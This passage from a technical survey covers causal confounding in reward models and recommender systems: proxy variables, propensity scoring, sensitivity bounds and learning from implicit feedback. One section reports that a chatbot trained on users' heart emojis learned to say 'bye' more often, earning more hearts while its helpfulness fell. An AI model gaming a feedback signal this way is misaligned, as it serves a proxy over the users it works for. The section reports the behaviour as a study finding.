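Requests for help look different from attempts to provoke harm, and a model can easily detect the difference in the text. If the kind of prompt goes along with the objective during training, the model may treat it as a cause of the reward. To prevent this, the adversarial model includes a small network that tries to guess the objective from the features. The training problem is

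$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \max_{\phi}\ \ \mathcal{L}_R(\theta, w) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta,\phi)$$

$\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss for predicting preferences, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the guesses, which is low when the guesses are good. Training adjusts the guessing network's parameters $\phi$ to improve the guesses. It adjusts $\theta$, the parameters of the network that computes the features, to predict preferences well while making the guesses worse. The parameters of the two heads are $w$, and the weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiment. If the features contain no information about the objective, the guessing network can do no better than a coin toss, a loss of about 0.69 per text.

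Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want to remove the influence of the kind of prompt, but real logs don't label it, so they use the objective as a substitute. At 50% alignment, the objective is unrelated to the kind of prompt and the penalty has little to remove, which is consistent with the small gain over the multihead model (0.8 points). The gain is largest at 80% alignment (2.7 points).

The penalty can also remove features that matter. A reward model can ignore a feature of the prompt only if that feature adds the same amount to the reward of both responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is rarely the case. For example, a summary should usually be more concise than a story, so the model needs information about the task to score length. If one group of users mostly wants summaries and another mostly wants stories, the penalty pushes the model to discard that information.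 In HH-RLHF, whether a request is dangerous probably affects how good a refusal is, and it is also one of the main differences between the two kinds of prompt.

The preference loss should preserve useful features, because predictions get worse without them. At 100% alignment, though, each head is trained on only one kind of prompt, so it doesn't need features that only distinguish the two kinds. The penalty can then remove those features without lowering training accuracy, even if the model would need them for mismatched cases. This may be why the adversarial model came last at 100% alignment, although it was only 0.3 points behind the multihead model.

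*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates features that affect the reward from features that don't. Its reward model predicted preferences better than earlier models on unfamiliar datasets. The paper addresses misleading features of the texts, not differences between users.

### A history that is right 75% of the time

All three models were given the user's objective, so the experiment tests the effect of limited overlap when the confounder is known. It doesn't test a hidden confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real systems can't observe the objective directly. They suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring the objective from demographic data or past interactions. A personalized reward model that receives a user's history already attempts to infer the objective from past interactions, at least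 implicitly.

How well this works depends on how accurately the history reveals the objective. Suppose that in the expert example, the history identifies a user's type correctly 75% of the time, for experts and novices alike. Sorting the same 2,000 comparisons by inferred type gives these rates for detail:

| | Technical prompts | Other prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred experts | 495 of 650 (76%) | 180 of 350 (51%) | 25 points |
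| Inferred novices | 205 of 350 (59%) | 220 of 650 (34%) | 25 points |

The false gap falls only from 30 points to about 25, because each inferred group still mixes the real types and the prompt helps to tell them apart. Among inferred experts, 92% of the technical prompts come from real experts, but only 43% of the other prompts do. The prompt is a better clue to the user's type than the history here, since it matches the type 80% of the time.

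A reward model trained on this log would predict a 59% probability that an inferred novice with a technical prompt prefers the detailed answer. This prediction is correct as long as users choose their own prompts. But if the chatbot started suggesting technical questions to everyone, only 42.5% of inferred novices would prefer the detailed answer, and the model would choose the wrong answer for most of them.

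Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, explains that adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves a bias at any sample size. A more accurate history helps, but it has to be very accurate. The gap is still 14 points if the history is right 90% of the time, 8 points at 95%, and 2 points at 99%.

A longer history could provide that accuracy. *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* (Kallus, Mao and Udell, 2018) shows that many noisy measurements can reduce the bias. If a history contains five independent clues that are each right 75% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 90% of the time, and with nine clues this rises to 95%. But clues in a real history often share their errors. For example, a novice who spends a month pasting in questions from her boss will look like an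 expert in every one of them.

### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows how often the history is wrong, it is possible to remove the bias without finding out which users were misclassified. Pearl describes the method, which he adapted from work by Greenland and Lash. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of experts who look like novices and $\delta$ the share of novices who look like experts. For any group of comparisons, the number that came from real experts is

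$$n_{\text{expert}} = \frac{(1-\delta)\, n_{\text{looks expert}} - \delta\, n_{\text{looks novice}}}{1-\varepsilon-\delta}$$

For technical prompts this gives $(0.75 \times 650 - 0.25 \times 350)/0.5 = 800$. The same formula applied to the comparisons that detail won gives $(0.75 \times 495 - 0.25 \times 205)/0.5 = 640$. Experts with technical prompts therefore preferred detail in 640 of 800 comparisons, or 80%, which is the true rate. Repeating this for the other groups removes the false gap.

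The correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the developer believes that the history identifies a user's type correctly 85% of the time, a gap of 18 points remains. If the developer believes 65%, the formula attributes 833 wins for detail on technical prompts to experts, although the log contains only 700. That result is impossible, so the developer can at least notice the mistake. A developer could estimate the error rates by asking a sample of users about their expertise. The correction also requires that the errors not depend on the current prompt or the verdict. The corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample than they would if the type were recorded.

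A user's objective is usually more complicated than a choice between two types. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) extends the result to confounders with several continuous dimensions. The proxy needs at least as many dimensions as the confounder, and apart from random noise, different values of the confounder must produce different values of the proxy. So the result wouldn't cover a history that reveals how strongly users feel about detail but not whether they like or dislike it. The researcher still has to know how the proxy's errors arise.

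### Two proxies with unknown errors

*Proximal causal inference* uses two proxies, which removes the need to know the error rates. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proves that this can identify the causal effect. Suppose a user's past prompts give one clue about expertise and their past choices give another, each right 75% of the time, with independent errors.

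For technical prompts, when a user's past prompts suggest an expert, their past choices also suggest an expert 71% of the time, and detail wins 76% of the time. When the past prompts suggest a novice, these rates are 54% and 59%. Both rates fall by 17 points because both depend on the share of real experts. Among all users, past choices suggest an expert 50% of the time. Extending the line through the two pairs of rates to 50% gives a win rate of 55% for detail, which is correct. For other prompts, the rates are 46% and 51% when past prompts suggest an expert, and 29% and 34% when they suggest a novice. The line through these pairs also gives 55%.

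In symbols, let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the rates at which past choices suggest an expert when past prompts suggest an expert or a novice, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the rates at which detail wins in those two cases, and let $q$ be the overall rate at which past choices suggest an expert. Then

$$P(\text{detail} \mid do(x)) = m_1 + (q - q_1)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{q_1 - q_0}$$

The formula doesn't use the 75%. With more complicated proxies, a *bridge function* replaces the straight line. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) notes that the estimates depend on specifying this function correctly.

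The method replaces knowledge of the error rates with assumptions about how the clues relate to everything else. Real histories could violate them in several ways:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Among users of the same type, past prompts and past choices are unrelated | The choices were between answers to those same prompts |
| Among users of the same type, past choices are unrelated to the current prompt | A user who chose a detailed answer asks a technical follow-up question |
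| Among users of the same type with the same current prompt, past prompts are unrelated to the verdict | Months of technical questions have taught the user to like detail |
| Both clues carry enough information about the type | There are more types of user than the clues can distinguish |

Data can provide some evidence on whether the last assumption holds. When there are two types, Miao and colleagues require the two clues to be correlated within each kind of prompt, which a researcher can check. The other three assumptions involve the unobserved type, so no test can confirm them, as *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) points out.

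Most histories are text. To extract proxies for a hidden trait from a person's writing, *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) recommends taking two separate texts from before the treatment and having a different language model guess the trait from each. Two guesses from the same text share its peculiarities, so their errors aren't independent. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, simple classifiers produced estimates of 1.30 and 1.34 from separate texts, but 1.43 and 1.41 from a single text.

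Separate texts aren't always independent either. In a test with real clinical notes and simulated treatments, some patients had lung cancer, which affected both of their notes but wasn't the trait under study. To catch such problems, Chen and colleagues measure the association between the two guesses and stop if it is too weak or too strong. Their upper limit was an odds ratio of 2. In the expert example, two valid clues have an odds ratio of 2.8, so this limit would reject them. The right limit depends on how accurate the clues are, which the researcher doesn't know.

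Nobody seems to have applied these methods to reward models trained on people's preferences. The closest work is on recommenders, where *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) combines proxies with records of what users were shown. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses past and present observations as proxies to identify a confounded reward, but it doesn't learn that reward from people's choices between responses.

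In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study a similar problem in which users choose the language model that answers them and then rate the result. Someone who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its answers more highly. Jin and Syrgkanis take unbiased ratings from a small experiment that assigns models at random, rather than relying on proxies, and use the much larger log only to make the estimates more precise.

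## Logs from a system that saw more of the history

A user's objective can influence both the prompt and the verdict, and a log may contain little information about it. A recommender's or chatbot's choice of response, however, can depend on the user only through the data the system receives, and its operator can record those data. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, therefore argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that confounding of the shown item is avoidable in principle. They describe how ordinary engineering brings it back when developers train a new model without some of the information that the old system used.

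### A missing part of the history

Suppose a chatbot reads each user's whole history, and the early part shows whether the user can program. Half the users can. When users ask how to tidy a spreadsheet, the chatbot gives them either a script or a written explanation. The script satisfies 80% of programmers and 20% of other users, while the explanation satisfies 60% of each group. The chatbot gives the script to 90% of programmers and 10% of the others. The table shows how many users were satisfied in a log of 1,000 requests.

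| | Script | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 360 of 450 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Others | 10 of 50 (20%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| All users | 370 of 500 (74%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

A developer now trains a model that reads only recent messages, which reveal nothing about programming. The model learns the bottom row, so a chatbot that follows it gives everyone the script, and satisfaction falls from 67% to 50%. A system without the early history can satisfy at most 60% of these users, so 7 points of the drop were unavoidable and confounding caused the other 10.

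Let $a$ be the response and $c$ the outcome, such as a click or a satisfied user. The new model reads $x_1$ but not $x_2$. Splitting users by $x_2$ gives

$$P(c \mid do(a), x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid do(a), x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid do(a), x_1)$$

If the old system used only $x_1$, $x_2$ and random numbers, nothing else can influence both its choice and the outcome. We can then replace $do(a)$ with $a$ in the first factor. We can drop $do(a)$ from the second factor, because choosing a response doesn't change a history that already exists:

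$$P(c \mid do(a), x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid a, x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

A model trained without $x_2$ learns something else:

$$P(c \mid a, x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid a, x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid a, x_1)$$

Programmers make up 50% of all users but 90% of those who got the script, so the model learns $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ instead of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$. The two averages differ only in how much weight they give to programmers and to other users.

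The weights are the same if the old system's choice didn't depend on $x_2$ among users with the same $x_1$. The new model can then leave out $x_2$, even if $x_2$ strongly affects what users like. It can also leave out $x_2$ if $x_2$ makes no difference to the outcome once $a$ and $x_1$ are known.

### Adding a feature and removing it again

Merkov and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten items and two user features, each with five possible values, using 400,000 samples. Each day, the system trained a click model on the previous day's log. It then showed the item with the highest predicted click rate, except when it occasionally chose an item at random.

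| Day | Features used to choose items | Training log | Confounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (random choice) | None | No |
| 1 | $x_1$ | Day 0 | No |
| 2 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Day 1 | No |
| 3 | $x_1$ | Day 2 | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | $x_1$ | Previous day | No |

The click rate dropped on day 3 and recovered on day 4. The system still lacked $x_2$ on day 4, so losing it can't explain the recovery. The training procedure was the same on days 1, 3, 4 and 5. The difference was that the log from day 2 came from a system that used $x_2$.

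Waiting a day solved the problem in this simulation, but it doesn't help during an A/B test, in which two versions of a system serve different users at the same time. Merkov and colleagues simulated a test of a version with $x_1$ against a version with both features, and trained both on the combined log. The version with $x_1$ remained confounded for as long as the test ran. Training each version on its own log avoided the confounding but left each with less data.

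In the chatbot example, suppose the old system serves 9,000 users and the version without the early history serves 1,000, all of whom get the script. The script's success rate in the combined log is 70%, so the new version keeps choosing it, although it satisfies only half of that version's own users. The test would then compare 67% with 50%, which would overstate the value of the early history, because a well-trained version without it could reach 60%.

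Splitting a system into parts can have the same effect. An online shop might use one model to predict clicks and another to predict sales after a click, then multiply the two probabilities and show the item with the highest result. If each model uses a feature the other lacks, then each lacks a feature that influenced which items were shown in its training log. Adding a feature to the click model can improve its predictions while confounding the sales model.

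Merkov and colleagues call these problems pervasive but have no survey to support this. They reason that many companies are known to build systems from several models, and that no published work describes a strategy for avoiding the confounding. They describe their view of A/B testing as "reasonably informed speculation".

### Recorded probabilities and random exploration

A developer who can't use $x_2$ can still correct the estimates if the log contains the *propensity* of each response, which is the probability that the old system would choose it for that user. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) divides each recorded outcome by this probability:

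$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the logging policy, $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation, and $\hat V$ is the estimated success rate of $\pi$. For a chatbot that always gives the script, the sum is $360/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 500$ successes per 1,000 users. For one that always explains, it is $30/0.1 + 270/0.9 = 600$. Both figures are correct, and computing them doesn't require knowing which users can program.

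In *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on Criteo's live system, which chooses the layout of advertising banners. They wanted a model that used fewer features, for privacy reasons. Their method keeps only the banners that users clicked and, for each one, samples another layout using the old system's probabilities. It then trains a model to tell the clicked layouts from the sampled ones. A layout that is more common among the clicked layouts than the sampled ones gets more clicks than expected from how often the system showed it.

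In the chatbot example, the log has 370 successes with the script and 300 with the explanation. Redrawing the response for each of these 670 requests would produce 379 scripts and 291 explanations on average. Scripts are less common among the successes than among the redraws, so the method correctly prefers the explanation. When features are missing, the method isn't guaranteed to prefer the better response. With two responses, it gives most weight to users for whom the old system's choice was least certain, and those users may not be typical.

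An ordinary click model with the reduced features got 92% to 95% as many clicks as the full production model. The new method got 98% to 99% with the same reduced features, so most of the ordinary model's loss seems to have come from confounding rather than from the missing information. With all features, the new method also beat the production model by 0.4% to 0.5%, so a small part of its advantage probably comes from something other than correcting for confounding.

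The correction also requires some randomness in the old system. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that unconfoundedness holds by construction when a system draws its actions at random with probabilities that depend on the recorded context. But this doesn't guarantee overlap. If the chatbot had given the script to every programmer and nobody else, the log would show a success rate of 80% and contain no evidence of how well the script works for the other half of the users. Its success rate across all users could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

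Criteo's system chose a layout uniformly at random 5% of the time. This exploration makes estimates possible, but they are often noisy because a success with a propensity of 1% counts as 100 successes. Even with correct propensities, a policy that Gilotte and colleagues optimized directly with IPS did well in the offline estimate but didn't match it online. They suspect that earlier banners slightly changed how users responded to later ones.

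### Reward models with truncated histories

Neither Criteo study involves reward models for language models, so applying their argument to truncated histories is an inference from the formula. The conditions for this confounding seem easy to meet. A chatbot may have access to months of conversation when it writes its answers, while developers train the reward model on only the last few turns to save computation or protect privacy. The omitted turns then correspond to $x_2$. This particular confounding may arise when the reward model is given less of the history than the chatbot had, but not when it is given more.

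Showing users two answers side by side doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the chatbot draws two answers independently for each request. A script and an explanation appear together for $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of programmers and also for 18% of the others, so both groups are equally represented in these comparisons. But if the chatbot gave the script to 50% of the others instead of 10%, half of them would see such a pair. Programmers would then make only about a quarter of these comparisons, and the reward model would mostly learn the other users' preference.

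IPS is hard to use with whole responses, because the probability of any exact text is tiny. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose logging the shown response with one that the system could have given but didn't, and the ratio of their probabilities. If the shown response was twice as likely as the other, then which of the two the user saw was random, with odds of 2 to 1, so each request is an experiment on one user. Averaging over many requests gives the effect of a feature such as friendliness, even if hidden traits influenced both the user's taste and the candidate responses.

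The result is the effect of friendly responses as this chatbot writes them, including anything else that tends to come with friendliness, such as length. Athey and colleagues consider this the relevant quantity for a company deciding whether to make its chatbot friendlier. Getting the second response doubles the cost of calling the model, but the company can do this later and only for a sample of requests. Some providers don't reveal probabilities, in which case the company can estimate how often the model produces friendly responses by drawing several more, provided it saved the original input and can still run the same model.

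### When nobody knows the logging policy

Public datasets often lack the information that these corrections need. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a paper on educational software, urges developers to explore deliberately and to publish a description of the logging policy with the data. When users find films or products themselves, no such description could be complete, because a friend's advice can also influence what they choose.

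*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) treats the deployed system as a confounder when researchers use its log to evaluate a new one. To correct for this, it weights the data by propensities estimated from the log. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) objects that such estimates often assume the same propensity for every user.

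In the chatbot example, half of all logged responses are scripts, so a researcher without the early history would estimate a propensity of 0.5 for everyone. IPS then gives $370/0.5 = 740$ successes per 1,000 users, the same wrong answer as before. A common check is whether the weights $\pi/\hat\pi_0$ average 1, where $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated propensity. Here 500 responses have a weight of 2 and 500 have a weight of 0, so the log passes. Jeunen and London prove that this check always passes when the estimated propensities are the overall frequencies of the actions.

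They also simulated two million choices between an item that pleases 70% of all users and one that pleases everyone in a minority but nobody else. With estimated propensities, IPS wrongly favored the minority item unless the logging policy was close to random. For instance, if the minority is 40% of users and the system shows the wrong item to 10% of each group, the minority item appears to please 86% of users instead of 40%.

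### The deconfounded recommender

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, try to recover the missing confounder from the log. They reason that the films a user has watched are evidence of why the user came to watch them. In their example, a woman who mostly watches westerns has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, although such films are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender would give the dramas little weight, but theirs gives them more because she had few chances to see such films.

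The method first fits a model of who watches what. It describes user $u$ by a vector $\pi_u$ and film $i$ by a vector $\lambda_i$, and uses their product to compute the expected exposure $\hat a_{ui}$. This number serves as a *substitute confounder* in a second model, which predicts ratings:

$$\hat y_{ui} = \theta_u \cdot \beta_i + \gamma_u\, \hat a_{ui}$$

The first term matches the user's tastes $\theta_u$ with the film's attributes $\beta_i$. The second adjusts for how likely this user was to see the film, and $\gamma_u$ determines the size of the adjustment.

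Wang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which users had also rated randomly chosen items (songs in Yahoo! R3 and coats in Coat). These ratings provide a fair test because the users' tastes didn't influence which items they rated. The table gives the mean squared error on the ratings of randomly chosen items for one type of recommender.

| | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.963 | 1.422 |
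| With propensity weights | 1.893 | 1.358 |
| Deconfounded | 1.768 | 1.341 |

Most other comparisons also favored the deconfounded version, but for new users in Coat, the error of the same recommender rose from 1.490 to 1.540.

The theory behind the method is more controversial. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased if the exposure model is right, no confounder affects exposure to only one item, and the number of items goes to infinity. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, reject the claim that a variable which explains the correlations among exposures also removes the confounding they share. Such a variable may miss part of the true confounder, or it may introduce a new bias by including a consequence of an exposure. Like Pearl, they stress that data alone can't rule out confounding.

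D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a linear example in which the same data fit both positive and negative effects, however many exposures the log records. He also proves that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the effects are identified only if there was no confounding. This holds even if the exposures fully determine the hidden confounder, because users with the same viewing record would then all have the same value of the confounder, and the log could not show how people with another value respond to that record. Imai and Jiang also emphasize this lack of overlap in their *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019).

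*Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* applies the criticism to recommenders with a small example. Suppose 50% of all users are wealthy, but only 20% of those with a certain exposure record are, and 60% of the people with that record like an item. If none of the wealthy people with the record like it, 75% of the others with the record must. Weighting the two groups by their shares among all users gives an approval rate of 37.5%. If all the wealthy people with the record like it, half of the others do, and the rate is 75%. Both rates are consistent with the log. The paper reports a slightly wider range, 33% to 78%, which doesn't follow from its inputs.

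Yixin Wang and David Blei, who developed the general method, defend it in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). They accept that it can't handle unobserved confounders of a single exposure and that it makes estimates more variable, but they maintain that its foundations are intact. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they argue that it finds confounders that are "effectively observed" because they leave traces in many exposures, and that it doesn't extract information about truly unobserved ones. The paper on recommenders adds that D'Amour's examples rest on different assumptions, because the paper estimates the effect of one item at a time. Ogburn and colleagues reply that the theorem for this case requires an unusually strong form of overlap.

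The tests on random ratings show that the method can improve predictions, but they can't establish that it identifies the effects in a new dataset. The method also looks poorly suited to chat histories. Wang and Blei advise against using it when exposures influence one another, as in a time series, and in a conversation each answer affects what the user asks next.

### Bounds on hidden confounding

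*Sensitivity analysis* asks how wrong an estimate could be if the hidden confounding had a certain strength. D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) on the deconfounder considers this a more promising use of its ideas than a single estimate. A common version, used by Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, limits how far the propensity estimated from recorded data, $e(a,x)$, can be from the true propensity $e(a,x,u)$, which also depends on a hidden variable $u$:

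$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)} \cdot \frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)} \le \Gamma$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the chatbot example, the estimated propensity of the script is 50%, or odds of 1, while the true odds are 9 for programmers and 1/9 for the others. The smallest $\Gamma$ that covers both is 9.

A person who got the script then has a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ if their true propensity was 90% and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ if it was 10%. The weights must average 1, so at most 10% of these people can have a weight of 5. If everyone with a weight of 5 was dissatisfied, the script's success rate is $0.74 \times 0.56$, or 41%. If they were all satisfied, it is $0.10 \times 5 + 0.64 \times 0.56$, or 86%. The same calculation for the explanation gives 33% to 78%. The true rates of 50% and 60% lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which response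 is better.

The bounds are still useful because they show how fragile the script's apparent advantage is. The two ranges remain separate only if $\Gamma$ is below about 1.54, meaning every user's true propensity was between 39% and 61%. A developer who knows that the old system personalized its answers heavily has no reason to believe the propensities were that close to even.

Hess and colleagues use such bounds to choose the policy with the best worst case. In simulations where they knew the true $\Gamma$, their policy did slightly worse than a standard method when confounding was weak and better when it was strong. At $\Gamma = 2$, it improved on random treatment by 1.12 points, compared with 1.31 for the standard method. At $\Gamma = 10$, it improved by 0.64 points, compared with 0.06 for the standard method.

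The log doesn't reveal $\Gamma$, so someone has to choose it. The Robust Deconfounder, an earlier method for recommenders, uses one limit for all users and items. *PUID* (Li, 2026) estimates a separate limit for each user-item pair, assuming that hidden confounding is weak where recorded features predict exposure well. But random exploration also makes exposure hard to predict, and it reduces confounding, so this rule could produce needlessly wide bounds for the least confounded data.

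A few randomized observations can help more than a better guess at $\Gamma$. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) shows that using random ratings only to tune a propensity model leaves some bias, because the model still lacks the hidden variable. Its method instead adjusts the weights of individual ratings until the weighted error in the large log matches the error in the random sample. In the chatbot example, giving the script to 100 randomly chosen users would yield a success rate of about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to show that the log's 74% is wrong. Showing that the explanation is better would take several hundred users for each response.

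## Rewards learned from copies and clicks

If a system assigns responses to users at random, users' hidden traits can't affect which responses they see. But most users never say what they think of a response. They copy it, click thumbs up or down, or do nothing, so a log of reactions is a selected sample of opinions even under random assignment.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users give to messages from Meta's chatbot. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often as a friendly end to a conversation, and are twice as likely to give one to a message containing "bye". Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on this reward and tested them on randomly assigned users. The most strongly trained version got 28% more hearts, but it also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and its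 helpfulness score fell by 16%. Random assignment shows that the training caused the increase in hearts, but not that users liked the messages more.

Ratings have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, warns that people who click thumbs up or down are self-selected and may mostly rate very good and very bad answers.

### Four groups behind one signal

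Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from signals such as copies. Users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. The method therefore treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

$$F = L \cdot T$$

ImplicitRM estimates the probability $p$ that a user likes a given response to a given prompt ($L = 1$) and the probability $t$ that the user is inclined to act ($T = 1$). It assumes that $L$ and $T$ are independent for a given prompt and response, so the probability that the log shows a copy ($F = 1$) is $pt$.

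The two variables divide all cases into four groups. The last two columns give their shares for $p=0.6$ and $t=0.5$.

| Group | Copy? | Share of all cases | Share of cases without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, acts | Yes | 30% | – |
| Likes it, doesn't act | No | 30% | 43% |
| Dislikes it, would act | No | 20% | 29% |
| Dislikes it, doesn't act | No | 20% | 29% |

A copy proves that the user liked the response. Without a copy, ImplicitRM computes the probabilities that the user liked it ($g$) and was inclined to act ($a$):

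$$g = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}, \qquad a = \frac{(1-p)\,t}{1-pt}$$

Both are 1 if there is a copy. These numbers replace the missing labels in two ordinary cross-entropy losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g_i \log p_i + (1-g_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{prop} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a_i \log t_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-t_i)\big]$$

A language model with fixed weights converts each prompt and response into a vector. Two small networks take this vector as input. One estimates $p$ and the other estimates $t$. Each training step computes $g$ and $a$ from the current estimates, then updates both networks while holding $g$ and $a$ fixed. After training, the network that estimates $p$ serves as the reward model.

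Wang and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss that the true likes would give. In the example, 30% of cases have a copy and a $g$ of 1, and the other 70% have a $g$ of 0.43. The average $g$ is 0.6, the true share of likes. The proof requires the group probabilities to be correct, but the method computes them from its own estimates of $p$ and $t$, so the theorem assumes much of what training is supposed to estimate.

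### Results with simulated copies

Wang and colleagues simulated the copies in their experiments. They took three datasets with ratings of helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, and split the responses at the median into liked and disliked. They then kept a copy for only some of the liked responses. The test data kept the true labels.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. The naive model treats every response without a copy as disliked. *Positive-unlabeled learning* covers methods for data with some known positives and no known negatives. The best method in each category varies by dataset.

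| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best propensity-based method | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Best method for unlabeled or noisy data | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM also had the lowest root mean squared error on all three datasets, though another method had a lower mean absolute error on two of them. Its advantage over the naive model was largest when few of the liked responses were copied. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of them were copied and 0.10 when 90% were.

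Part of the gain may not come from modeling the four groups. In one test, Wang and colleagues set to zero the probability of the group that likes a response without acting. This makes $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ identical to the naive loss, so the results should be about the same. But the reported $R^2$ on UltraFeedback is 0.446, three times the naive model's. Something else must have differed between the two models, perhaps the tuning.

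Wang and colleagues also tested the reward models by using them to train language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses 83.8% of the time when trained with the naive reward, 90.6% with the best competing reward and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM also came first on two other benchmarks and with a second language model. The judge, another language model, counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

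### 0.6 × 0.5 or 0.3 × 1

We can estimate only the product $pt$, even from an unlimited log. If 30% of users copy a response, perhaps 60% like it and half of those copy it, or 30% like it and all of them do.

ImplicitRM's training steps don't favor either explanation. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, the average of $g$ is 0.6, so $p$ doesn't change. If they are 0.3 and 1, $g$ is 0 for every case without a copy and its average is 0.3, so $p$ doesn't change either. The same is true of every other pair whose product is 0.3. One such pair is $p=1$ and $t=0.3$, which means that everyone likes the response, and it gives a preference loss of zero, the lowest possible value. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) had already described this problem with losses that fill in missing labels from the model's own predictions.

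The two networks are also interchangeable. Swapping $p$ and $t$ turns each loss into the other, and both networks have the same design and take the same vector as input, so only their random starting values determine which one learns what users like. If both started with identical weights, they would stay identical, and both outputs would move toward $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$.

A simulation can test whether a method separates what users like from what they act on, because its designer knows both. The ImplicitRM simulation tests this only in a limited way. Every liked response is initially marked as copied, and random masking then removes some of these marks. All liked responses therefore have the same chance of staying marked, regardless of their content, although ImplicitRM is meant for cases where this chance varies. The simulated users also act on half of the disliked responses, but the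 log doesn't show this because disliked responses are never marked as copied.

A higher $R^2$ doesn't prove separation either. Suppose everyone likes the same half of the responses and nobody likes the rest, and users copy 30% of the ones they like. The naive model predicts 0.3 for liked responses and 0 for the rest, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.02. Two networks that split the product evenly would predict 0.55 and 0, which raises $R^2$ to 0.59. Both models rank the responses in the same order.

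### What can separate liking from acting

The simplest assumption is that users copy the same fraction of the responses they like, whatever the kind of response. Copy rates are then proportional to liking rates, so they rank the kinds of response correctly. To get the actual liking rates, a researcher needs one more fact, such as that everyone likes a certain kind of response. The assumption is wrong if users are more likely to copy a factual answer they like than a conversational reply they like.

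Bekker and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that whether a user acts on an answer depends on fewer features than whether the user likes it. For instance, the chance of a copy might depend only on the kind of request, while liking also depends on the quality of the answer. They train two models in much the same way as ImplicitRM, but give the model that predicts actions only some of the features.

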